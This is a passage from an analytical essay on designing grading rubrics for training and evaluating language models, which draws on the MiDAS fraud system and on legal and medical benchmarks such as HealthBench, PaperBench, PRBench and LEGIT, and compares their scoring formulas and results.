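The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding unemployment benefit cases in October 2013. Under Michigan law, anyone who was overpaid had to repay the excess, but a finding of fraud also required intent. Fraud carried penalties of up to four times the benefits, plus interest.

A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of MiDAS in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system looked for discrepancies between the claimant's records and the employer's, in part by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no reply came within ten days, it recorded fraud without any evidence of intent.

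Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But 44 per cent is still far too high for accusations of fraud, so involving staff did not make up for the missing element.

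The encoding was at fault here in a way that Robodebt's was not, because the rule for fraud omitted a condition that the statute required. The agency was at fault for letting the system issue accusations that nobody had reviewed, and for relying on notices that many people never saw. A rubric contains the same error if it penalises a memo for "concealing" a weakness in Harrow's case whenever the memo fails to mention one, since the writer may have missed it.

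### Five faults to look for in a rubric

The cases suggest five faults that a rubric writer should expect. The table shows how each could enter a rubric for Harrow's dispute and how to look for it.

| Fault | Possible form in the rubric | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing element | Rewards a finding that Corbel used the formula, with no criterion on whether it was secret | Grade a memo that is sound except that it never discusses secrecy |
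| Proxy for an element | Counts the precautions a memo lists, in place of asking whether they were reasonable | Grade a memo that lists many trivial precautions |
| Silent interpretation | Makes Corbel prove its laboratory work without stating that this is North Carolina's rule | Have a second lawyer draft the criterion independently and compare |
| Outdated rule | Makes the defendant in a federal claim prove that others could readily find out the secret | Record the source and date of each criterion, and review it when the source changes |
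| False precision | Requires at least four precautions, or one exact figure for damages that experts would estimate differently | Ask several experts to grade memos close to the threshold |

A rubric can have several of these faults at once. Robodebt's average was a proxy, and it also produced debts to the dollar from data that could not support that precision. MYCIN, a medical expert system, attached a number to its confidence in each conclusion. The developers who later linked SHYSTER to MYCIN-style rules avoided this form of false precision by leaving the numbers out, because they saw no scientific way to establish how certain a legal fact is. A judge model's probabilities have the same problem unless someone has compared them with expert decisions.

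### Cheap encoding and expensive checking

Language models can draft rules for a statute, or criteria for a prompt, in minutes. In 2024, Santosh and colleagues considered it an open question whether models could turn large bodies of legal material into legally correct representations. Models have improved a great deal since then, and drafting is probably no longer the main bottleneck.

However, most of the failures above did not come from the expense of drafting. A model used to implement Robodebt's specification would have produced the same unlawful debts sooner. The copyright coders differed because the text left choices open, and a model that encodes the text has to make those choices too. It may leave them unrecorded unless its instructions require a note of each one.

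Because drafts take little effort to produce, a rubric writer can have models produce several encodings independently, run them all on the same invented memos or facts, and send a lawyer only the cases in which the results differ. This check compares what the encodings do, which matters more than whether their terms have the same names. It would expose many unstated interpretations, but it would miss any mistake that all the drafts share. Several of Escher's teams independently formed the same false belief about fraud and student loans, and drafts from a single model are likely to share even more errors.

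The remaining work is reviewing the criteria. A training set of 1,000 prompts with 20 criteria each has 20,000 criteria, which would take a lawyer 333 hours to review at one minute each. If many of the prompts concern the same legal claim, the lawyer can check its conditions and exceptions once and then review only what changes with the facts.

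## Rubrics in medicine, research and professional work

Physicians, lawyers and researchers have written tens of thousands of criteria for published rubrics. Most of these rubrics belong to benchmarks, which grade finished models, but developers can use the same criteria as rewards. The rubrics are also a good record of which dependencies experts write down when they have time to be careful.

### HealthBench

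OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 conversations about health, some with patients and some with clinicians. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) counts 48,562 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge model marks each one as met or not met, and the score is the usual flat sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points.

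Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their company's medical assistant on HealthBench. In a short example from their paper, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a clinician reports that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is falling.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 |
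| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with specific doses | +8 |

The assistant mentioned fluids but did not tell the clinician to call for help or give a dose, so its response earned (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12. A response that advises calling for help only in its last paragraph would meet neither of the criteria about emergency help. Together, these criteria give 10 points for prompt advice, 0 for late advice and −10 for none, which is a simple way to grade a dimension in steps.

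The penalty also works as a weak prerequisite. Without a call for help, perfect treatment advice earns 0.2, whereas it would earn 0.6 if there were no penalty. But the deduction is fixed, so it matters less as the rubric grows. If the rubric had another 40 points for details of treatment, a response that met all the treatment criteria but omitted the call for help would score 0.69.

Accounts of the benchmark differ on how it handles negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero. Akyürek and colleagues, who follow HealthBench's method, average the scores first and raise the average to zero if it is negative. If the first method were used in training, responses scoring −0.4 and −0.12 would both get a reward of zero, and the policy would not learn that the second is better.

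HealthBench handles activation mainly by giving each conversation its own criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI-written search summaries, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, and 35,028 of them each applied to only one conversation. The rest came from a short list of "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. About 30 per cent of the criteria described content to avoid.

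*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which grades summaries of clinical evidence, uses a template with optional criteria. One appears only in the 34 items whose source gives a reason to lower confidence in the evidence. The denominator excludes criteria that don't apply, so they don't lower a response's score. The benchmark also tests each criterion by giving the judge model an empty answer and requiring the verdict "not met" every time. A penalty worded "Fails to direct the user to emergency help" would not pass this test, because an empty answer meets it. Penalties must therefore describe something the response did.

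These methods work for conditions that the rubric's author can settle from the prompt, but conditions that depend on the response need another method. Such conditions seem to be common. Lv and colleagues had a language model mark which of HealthBench's criteria are prerequisites or activation conditions for others, and used these links to improve training. The model marked an average of 10.92 links per rubric, and the rubrics averaged 11.48 criteria.

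### "At least one of the following"

Some dependencies occur within a single criterion. Many criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, require "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split each such criterion into separate items, divided its points equally among those items, and had the same judge model grade the same responses again.

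Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the models involved. Splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 18.9 points. The effect reverses for penalties, because a response that commits one of several faults no longer receives the full penalty. The ranking of six models stayed the same. That is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, which compares answers to the same prompt.

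Dixit and Hosseini advise rubric writers to split such requirements into separate items and divide the points among them. That suits a list of things a good response should contain, but it is wrong for alternatives. If three treatments are equally acceptable and the criterion is worth 6 points, a response that recommends one of them deserves all 6, but the split version gives it 2. Dixit and Hosseini accept that "at least one" may be what the writer meant. The rules of the nationality program suggest a better repair, which is to judge each alternative separately and count only the highest score. For "all of the following", the formula can take the lowest score.

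### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The team wrote each rubric with one of the replicated paper's authors, which took weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree whose root is the replication of the whole paper and whose branches are its contributions. The leaves, 8,316 across all 20 papers, are requirements that a judge model marks as passed or failed. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

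One paper forecasts which examples a language model will forget during further training and finds that removing one component makes the forecasts less accurate. The requirements below are simplified from the benchmark, but the weights are invented.

| Leaf | Type | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has written code for the forecasts | Code development | 1 | Pass |
| The code has run and recorded its scores | Execution | 1 | Pass |
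| The scores fall when the component is removed | Result match | 2 | Fail |

This branch scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. If it has 3 of the 10 units of weight directly below the root, it adds 0.15 to the total.

The leaf about results controls 2/4 × 3/10 = 0.15 of the total. Multiplying the weights along each path turns the whole tree into a flat weighted sum over its leaves, so the tree expresses no dependence that a flat sum could not. But the tree does keep a branch's weight from depending on how many leaves it has. One of the rubrics has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 concern execution and only 22 concern results. Adding another hundred execution leaves to a branch would not increase that branch's weight.

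The benchmark has one strict prerequisite, which is separate from the weights. A submission without a script to reproduce its results gets zero on every execution and result leaf. The judge checks result leaves against the output of a fresh run and does not see the source code, so it cannot conclude that an experiment worked just because the code looks plausible. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the leaves gives only a hint of how they depend on each other, and suggest dependency graphs as future work.

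### Mind2Web 2

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), from Ohio State University and Amazon, has a tree that can express necessary conditions. Its 130 tasks require long searches of the web, and its trees average 50 nodes. Each node is either critical or non-critical, and a parent's score follows three rules:

- If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
- If every critical child scores 1, the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children.
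- If all the children are critical and all score 1, the parent scores 1.

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, and each piece is non-critical. A response that gets four of the five pieces right scores 0.8 if the total is within budget and 0 if it is not. A flat average of the six nodes would give 0.83 and 0.67, so overspending would lower the score only slightly.

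When a critical condition fails, its parent scores 0, but the levels above can still earn credit unless the parent is also critical. The conditions for the wardrobe, for instance, are all critical, so a wardrobe that fails one scores 0, but the response can still earn credit for the other four pieces.

Some nodes are also sequential. If a task asks for a certain paper and then for its first author's email address, a response with the wrong paper gets nothing for the address. This is hard gating, and it suits these tasks because the judge model is rarely wrong about them. In a check of 720 judgements on leaves, the judge was responsible for only 7 errors. If errors are independent, a faultless response would pass ten critical nodes about 90 per cent of the time at that rate, but only 35 per cent of the time with a judge that is wrong one time in ten.

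### Rubrics as Rewards

For *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025), Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models used a reference answer to write an average of 7.5 criteria per question, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy they trained was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring. In explicit scoring, the judge model marks each criterion separately and a flat sum combines the marks, with weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single mark from 1 to 10.

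A published example shows how explicit scoring can give partial credit to a dangerous recommendation. A patient has dangerously acidic blood, and a standard formula gives a total of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. A response that recommends all 780 at once can still score 2 / 5.3 = 0.38, with credit for the formula, the patient's data and the interpretation of the test results.

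The example's pitfall, failing to mention the risks "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered", contains an activation condition. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the fault earns the points, but this one describes the fault itself. A judge that took it literally would give the dangerous response another 0.9 for omitting the warning, raising its score to 0.55.

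Training with rubrics worked well overall. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, implicit scoring produced these results:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Single mark, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

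The importance labels contributed little. In a separate test, the policy scored 37.2 per cent with them and 38.8 per cent without, though using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent.

Implicit scoring did better overall than explicit scoring, which is some evidence against using code to combine the scores for each criterion. A judge that sees the whole rubric can mark down a dangerous dose even if the arithmetic is good. But the explicit scoring was a flat sum with hand-picked weights, not a formula that included the dependencies between criteria. The rubrics were also short, whereas the models that failed to find every significant distinction between two cases had to work through a hierarchy.

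### PRBench

Scale AI's PRBench covers law and finance. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The 500 legal tasks include 9,092 of the criteria, and everyone who contributed to these tasks had a law degree. Experts placed each criterion at one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a weight between −10 and +10. PRBench calculates scores with the same formula as HealthBench.

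Independent experts accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid. They agreed less about whether a response met a given criterion. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.59 between two experts grading the same responses and 0.61 between the best judge model and the experts.

The sample legal task concerns a client in New Hampshire charged with wiretapping for recording a police officer. State law requires both parties to consent to a recording, but only where the speaker can reasonably expect privacy. Three criteria, worth 8 points each, reward concluding that the officer had no such expectation: one for the public setting, one for the search of the client's home, and one for both places. A response that reaches the combined conclusion could earn all 24 points, although the benchmark's rules forbid repetition.

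The rubric also rewards two other defences, free speech and the client's lack of intent to break the law. Any one of the three might end the prosecution, so in law they are alternatives. But the client asked about strategy, and a good defence lawyer would raise all three, so it is right to add up the credit here rather than count only the highest score.

### What the formulas can express

In the table, "wording" means that the formula cannot express the relation, so a criterion's text has to state it and the judge model has to apply it.

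| Design | Necessary conditions | Alternatives | Exceptions | Activation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Large weights only | Wording | Wording | Criteria chosen for each conversation | Between all criteria |
| PaperBench | The reproduction script | Wording | Wording | Scope set for each paper | Between all leaves, if there is a script |
| Mind2Web 2 | Critical and sequential nodes | Wording | Wording | Tree written for each task | Between non-critical siblings |
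| Rubrics as Rewards, explicit | Large weights only | Wording | Wording | Criteria written for each prompt, and wording | Between all criteria |
| Rubrics as Rewards, implicit | Left to the judge | Left to the judge | Left to the judge | Criteria written for each prompt, then left to the judge | Left to the judge |
| PRBench | Large weights only | Wording | Wording | Criteria written for each prompt | Between all criteria |

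Legal formalisms would help most with alternatives and exceptions, which none of these formulas can express. The dependency graphs of Lv and colleagues do not cover alternatives either. Law also offers a way to handle conditions that depend on the response. The bicarbonate pitfall could become two criteria, one for recommending the full dose at once (score d) and one for warning of the risks (score r). Code could then make the penalty proportional to d(1 − r), which is zero for any response that recommends a safe dose.

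Compensation, by contrast, should be restricted, because most of the designs let high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others too freely. Mind2Web 2 allows it only among sibling criteria that the rubric's author has marked as non-critical, much as a court weighs factors only within an issue.

### Doubt and partial success

Medicine needs thresholds for acting that vary with the consequences of a wrong decision, whereas civil courts use the same threshold for most claims. Suppose missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Sending the patient is then the better choice whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. A criterion should therefore test whether the advice was sensible given the risk, since advising a patient to go to hospital can be right even if the patient turns out to be well.

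Medical rubrics should also reflect the strength of the evidence. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for letting physicians set weights without any formal link to the quality of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead derives its criteria from clinical guidelines, using GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence is. The ranking of courts is a poor model for rating evidence, because a higher court's ruling binds lower courts even if it was unwise, whereas a better trial can overturn the standard treatment.

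Physicians also disagree about the grading itself. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5 per cent. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Rubric writers could therefore prevent some disagreements by adding the missing facts, although ambiguity and missing context explain only about 3 per cent of the variation. For the rest, the share of physicians who accept a response would be a more faithful target for the judge model than a forced yes or no. Estimating that share would require more graders, since at least half the cases had only two.

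Rubrics for research tasks need to give partial credit. A plaintiff who proves all but one element of a claim loses it, but an agent that writes correct code and fails to reproduce the final result has still done much of the work. All-or-nothing scoring would also provide little training signal on hard tasks, where every attempt might score zero. In mid-2025, the best system on Mind2Web 2 completed 28 per cent of the tasks perfectly but averaged 0.54 with partial credit. Starace and colleagues note that matching the results is, by definition, enough to replicate a paper, but they added the leaves for code and execution so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

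## Legal rubrics drawn from judgments and expert taxonomies

PRBench took 182 professionals to write, but court judgments already contain much of the material for a legal rubric, including the parties' arguments, the court's decision on each disputed point and the final order. Lee, On and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn 24,406 Korean judgments into a collection of rubrics called LEGIT.

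### From a judgment to a tree of issues

One of the cases concerns a person found dead on the floor with a rice cake in their mouth. The insurance beneficiaries claimed 54 million won, which the insurer had to pay only if the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. The court decided the points below, and LEGIT stores them as a tree with the court's order at the root.

| Place in the tree | Question | Court's conclusion |
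|---|---|---|
| Root | Must the insurer pay 54 million won? | Claim dismissed |
| 1 | Does the insurer owe the insurance money? | No |
| 1.1 | Was the death sudden and fortuitous? | Yes |
| 1.2 | Was the cause external, namely choking? | Not sufficiently proved |

The policy receives the facts and the claim, predicts the order and explains its reasoning. A judge model then checks each issue twice, first for whether the response covers it and then for whether the response reaches the court's conclusion. If N is the number of issues below the root, the score out of 10 is

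The score is 5 × (1 if the order is right, otherwise 0) + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues decided correctly / N).

A response that predicts dismissal and decides issues 1 and 1.2 as the court did, but never mentions issue 1.1, scores 5 + 1.33 + 2 = 8.33.

Partial credit distinguishes responses that would score the same if graded only on the court order they predict. In another case, a creditor wanted the court to cancel a deal that had left a debtor with less money for everyone else. Two models wrongly predicted that the other party to the deal would have to pay the creditor directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash still identified all three conditions for cancelling the deal, and it scored 3.43 by covering six of the seven issues and deciding four correctly. The other model mentioned only one of the three conditions and scored lower.

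The tree's shape doesn't affect the LEGIT score, because every issue below the root carries the same points wherever it sits. The score is a flat sum, except that a response must cover an issue to earn points for deciding it.

The tree also doesn't record how sub-issues combine, so LEGIT would store a claim that requires every condition in the same way as a claim that requires only one. The insurance claim required every condition, so a response that wrongly denies that the death was sudden can still be right that the insurer owes nothing. If any one condition had been enough, the same mistake might have been harmless because another condition could still have established the claim.

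Simply adding up the points in a tree-structured rubric can penalize one mistake several times. OpenAI's o3 wrongly treated a paramedic's notes as good evidence of choking. That error led it to get issue 1.2 wrong, then issue 1, then the order, so it lost 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 of the 10 points.

Lee and colleagues corrected the 300 test cases by hand but left the 24,106 training cases as the language model wrote them. Error rates in a sample of 50 training cases were low for rubrics that no lawyer wrote. Of these cases, 46 were fully answerable, three were partly answerable, and one was unanswerable because the facts were in an attachment. In five of the 50, the summary of facts contained non-neutral statements that may have hinted at the result.

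### How far lawyers and judge models agree

Seven Korean lawyers, split into two groups that could not confer, marked responses to 44 test cases containing 300 issues in total. Lee and colleagues measured agreement between the groups with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha for the total score was 0.87, above the usual minimum of 0.67. The marking took 12.78 hours across both groups, or about 77 seconds per issue for each group.

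Legal graders seldom agree so well. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points out of 18. For *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, three reviewers working blind reached a reliability of 0.63 on a different measure, also with a maximum of 1.

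The Korean lawyers had an easier task, because they compared each response with a judgment and were not asked to rate its reasoning. Half the total score also depends on whether the response predicted the right order, which is simple to check. The two groups agreed less closely when they labelled individual issues as "not covered", "covered but wrong" or "covered and right", with an average F1 score of 71 per cent. The figure of 0.87 is therefore evidence that lawyers can apply the rubric consistently, but not that they would rank the responses in the same order if they graded them as legal work.

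Agreement between lawyers and judge models varied widely:

| Judge model | Agreement with lawyers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.20 |

All of these models are at least a year old, so current ones may well do better. The judge models were too lenient, which is more dangerous in training than being too strict. They accepted legal concepts that resembled the court's but differed in law, and they rarely rejected something the lawyers had accepted.

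Lee and colleagues also had the judge model read the whole judgment and give a single mark from 0 to 10, using descriptions of what deserved 0, 3, 7 and 10. Of the ten pairs of GPT and Gemini judges, eight agreed better with the issue-by-issue rubric, one agreed equally well with both methods, and one agreed slightly better with the single mark. Some differences were large. For example, agreement between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.82 with the rubric and 0.26 with the single mark.

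The Korean comparison is good evidence for asking a judge about one issue at a time, but it doesn't show how to add up the answers. It measured the consistency of judges, and two judges can agree because they are generous in the same places. Its result need not conflict with that of Gunjal and colleagues, whose policy learned more from a single mark than from a flat sum. They measured the trained policy, and their judge had the list of criteria when it gave the mark.

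### Errors on sub-issues and on the issues above them

A legal conclusion should depend on the findings that support it. Lee and colleagues tested this by measuring how a response's accuracy on the issues it covered varied with how it had handled their sub-issues.

| Model | No sub-issue covered | At least one covered sub-issue wrong | All covered sub-issues right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 34% | 92% |
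| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 26% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 29% | 91% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 46% | 21% | 88% |

The pattern is strong and nearly identical across four quite different models, which suggests that the trees capture real dependence and that a rubric that ignores it loses information.

Lee and colleagues infer that errors spread upwards from sub-issues. That is plausible, and o3's mistake about the rice cake is a clear example. But the figures would look similar if some cases were harder at every level, or if a model first guessed the result and then wrote findings to fit it. One could test the inference directly by correcting one sub-issue partway through a response and letting the model continue.

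Between a fifth and a third of the parent issues were right despite a wrong sub-issue. Some of these are probably lucky, but others will be sound, because a response can misjudge one condition and still be right that another is missing. A formula that withheld all credit for the parent would penalize both equally. The tree would need labels for "and" and "or" to tell them apart.

### What training on the trees changed

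Lee and colleagues then used the LEGIT score as the reward for training a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 27B scored the responses during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored those in the final test. For comparison, they skipped this training and instead added legal sources to the model's prompt, either ones a search program had found or the ones the court had cited.

| Version of Gemma 3 4B | Order (of 5) | Coverage (of 2) | Correctness (of 3) | Total (of 10) |
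|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| With sources from a keyword search | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 4.42 |
| With the court's own sources | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 |
| Trained on the LEGIT score | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 |

Training raised the total by 0.79 points, and the order alone accounts for that gain. The points for issues barely changed, from 2.19 to 2.20, because the gain in correctness only just offset the loss in coverage. Coverage fell from about 60 to 54 per cent of the issues, while the share of covered issues the model got right rose from 56 to about 70 per cent. Supplying the court's sources, by contrast, raised coverage most.

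The choice of Gemma 3 27B as the training judge is a weakness, because its agreement with the lawyers was only 0.40, compared with 0.66 with the test judge. Using a second model for the test guards against some overfitting, but the lawyers did not grade the trained policy, so part of the measured gain could come from answers that both models overrate.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues compare this reward with one that gave 10 points for the right order and nothing otherwise. The policy trained on the order alone scored a total of 4.31, while the one trained on the LEGIT score reached 4.77, slightly below the 4.81 in the main results. The policy trained on the order alone was worse even at predicting the order.

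One likely reason is that the training signal is weak on hard cases. The policy generated eight responses per case, and if all eight predict the wrong order, only the points for issues can distinguish them. Training with the richer reward took more than twice as long (41.6 hours against 18.6), and each figure comes from a single run. Since neither reward uses the tree to combine scores, the comparison supports using more criteria but does not test whether structure would help.

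### Why coverage fell

According to Lee and colleagues, coverage fell because wrong reasoning is penalized more than omitting an issue, so the policy avoids subtle issues that might undermine its conclusions higher up the tree.

Their formula contains no such penalty. In a case with seven issues below the root, omitting an issue earns 0 points, covering it wrongly earns 2/7 (about 0.29), and covering it correctly earns 5/7 (about 0.71). Taken by itself, raising an issue therefore always scores higher than omitting it, even if the coverage is wrong.

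The explanation holds only if raising an issue harms the rest of the answer. We can roughly estimate how much harm is needed from the earlier table. Parent issues were right up to 25 percentage points less often when a sub-issue was wrong than when the response raised no sub-issue. If the wrong sub-issue caused that whole difference, the response would lose 0.25 × 3/7 ≈ 0.11 points on the parent, less than the 0.29 it gained by raising the sub-issue. Ignoring any effect on issues above the parent, leaving the issue out scores higher only if raising it also lowers the chance of a correct order by more than (0.29 − 0.11) / 5, or about 3.6 percentage points.

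An effect of that size is quite possible, and it would mean that the 5 points for the order caused the lost coverage and the tree had little to do with it. Other explanations fit equally well. The order changes the reward much more than any single issue does, so the policy may have improved its predictions while its coverage drifted. It could also have learned which kinds of claim Korean courts usually dismiss, which would raise the order score without any analysis. A run that kept the points for issues and removed the points for the order would help distinguish these explanations.

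Rubric writers should look at each component's score after training as well as the total. For a client who needs to know every weakness in a case, the untrained model with the right sources in its prompt could be more useful than the policy that scores 4.81.

### LexReward

Experts can also start from a general account of what a good legal answer contains. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts on a taxonomy for Chinese law, combining the experts' own requirements with errors they found in the answers of existing models. It has three parts, each with its own reward:

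- Style measures how closely the text resembles real judgments. A program compares five features with a sample of 1,000 judgments, including legal vocabulary, emotive words and sentence length.
- Element covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. A judge model scores each from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and the reward is the plain average.
- Chain covers the order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy of the reasoning steps. If the task prescribes the steps, a program checks them against rules about which steps must appear and in what order. Otherwise a judge model assesses them.

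The element reward is a flat sum with equal weights, so an answer with the right parties, facts and statute but the wrong decision could earn 0.75. The chain reward is closer to legal structure because an answer can lose credit for reaching damages before liability. But the rule-based check of "correctness" tests whether each step serves the right function in the argument, so an answer could follow the prescribed order and still misjudge the facts.

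Many answers tied on these scores, so Cai and colleagues used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then trained a separate reward model for each part on those pairs. They trained Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The table also includes reinforcement learning with a simpler reward, which is based on the final answer for element and chain, and on word overlap with a reference text for style.

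| Training | Style (of 10) | Element (average, %) | Chain (overall, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Fine-tuning, then the simpler reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Fine-tuning, then the LexReward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The element reward raised the score by six points over fine-tuning and improved results on all five of its tests, which include predicting charges and calculating sums of money. The chain reward, the most structured of the three, added only 0.41 points. On its tests, the model became slightly worse at identifying the legal dispute and remained worse than the untrained model at finding the legal basis.

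Cai and colleagues attribute the benefit to having several dimensions in the reward, but their own comparisons support this only weakly. When they used the rubrics to pick the best of five answers, the full element rubric reached 60.27 per cent and its statutes criterion alone reached 59.95. The full chain rubric reached 47.80 and its completeness criterion alone 47.43. A general-purpose reward model, trained on far more data, did better than the element reward model at this task and almost as well as the chain model. Cai and colleagues also merged the three reward models into one, which picked answers nearly as well as the element model but clearly worse than the style and chain models. They trained each policy on only one part of the taxonomy, so there is no result for a policy trained on all three.

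Style is the easiest part to score but also the easiest to misuse, because wrong judgments have the same recognisable vocabulary and rhythm as correct ones. Real Chinese judgments in the sample average about 65 characters a sentence, which may be a poor target for advice to a client.

### PLawBench and LegalEvolver

A taxonomy is more useful when someone fits it to each case. For *PLawBench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had legal experts define six general dimensions and then write roughly 12,500 specific criteria for 850 questions from Chinese legal practice, or about 15 per question.

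Some questions imitate a first conversation with a client who is upset, vague or hiding something. For example, a client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts do not meet the elements of fraud. Each criterion for these questions names a missing fact that could decide the case and that the model should ask about. Legal elements work well here because a list of what the law requires shows which facts the client has left out.

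For case analysis, the experts adapted the legal syllogism into four parts: statutes, facts, reasoning and conclusion. One question concerns a couple who divorced on paper, went on living together and won a lottery. A judge model without a rubric gave an answer 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, the same answer got 49:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 of 10 |
| Facts | 10 of 20 |
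| Reasoning | 24 of 30 |
| Statutes | 5 of 20 |

The rubric showed that the answer omitted a statute and had a gap in its argument about a receipt, where it relied on fraud but the experts expected a serious misunderstanding. The conclusion still earned full marks because the rubric adds the scores for its four parts. The rubric doesn't record whether fraud was the wrong ground, in which case some of that credit may be undeserved, or a defensible alternative, in which case the answer lost reasoning points it deserved. Lv and colleagues later labelled PLawBench's criteria by role so that a dependency graph could score them.

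Experts also disagree widely on what matters when they set weights. A correct result is worth an eighth of the marks in this PLawBench example and half in LEGIT. In *BenGER* it is one of ten dimensions that add up to 100.

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses legal structure at an earlier stage. Its agent searches four collections of Chinese legal sources, then predicts the statute, charge and prison term in criminal cases. Yang, Tan and colleagues wanted to reward good searches as well as good predictions. If someone borrows a phone and runs off with it, a search for "elements of the crime of fraud" is less useful than one that includes the facts that distinguish theft from fraud, such as whether the owner meant to give the phone away.

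A judge has to settle the charge before the sentence, so Yang and colleagues sort each attempt at a case into one of three groups:

1. The statute, charge and sentence are all right.
2. The statute and charge are right, but the sentence is wrong.
3. The statute or the charge is wrong, whatever the sentence.

The sorting requires the correct charge first, so a correct prison term for the wrong crime earns no credit. A language model compares attempts at the same case from different groups and proposes criteria that might explain the difference. Comparing attempts that differ only in the sentence produces criteria for sentencing searches, while comparing attempts that differ in the charge produces criteria for searches about the offence. Yang and colleagues keep a criterion only if it also favours the better attempt in held-out pairs, and they rebuild the criteria as the agent improves.

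The resulting 12 rubrics cover each combination of source and purpose. For each search, the system picks the one rubric that applies, and this selection works as an activation condition. It then takes a weighted sum of that rubric's criteria and averages the scores of all the searches. Averaging can discourage extra searches, because one with a below-average score lowers the reward even if it finds something useful. The separate reward for correct predictions may offset this.

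LegalEvolver averaged 61.5 per cent across two test sets, compared with 59.9 per cent for the same kind of training that rewarded only the outcome. It predicted the charge correctly in 79.4 per cent of single-defendant cases, compared with 78.2 per cent. Its advantage over a version with fixed rubrics grew in later rounds of training, so refreshing the criteria seems to have helped. None of the comparisons varied how the criteria were added up.

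| Project | How structure helps to find criteria | How structure enters the score |
|---|---|---|
| LEGIT | A tree of the issues the court decided | Only by requiring coverage before credit for a correct conclusion |
| LexReward, element | Four kinds of content in a legal answer | Not at all |
| LexReward, chain | The steps of legal reasoning | Required steps and their order, on tasks that prescribe them |
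| PLawBench | Missing elements, and the parts of a syllogism | Not at all, apart from a fixed number of points for each part |
| LegalEvolver | The charge comes before the sentence | In the choice of rubric for each search |

### The court's reasoning as the standard

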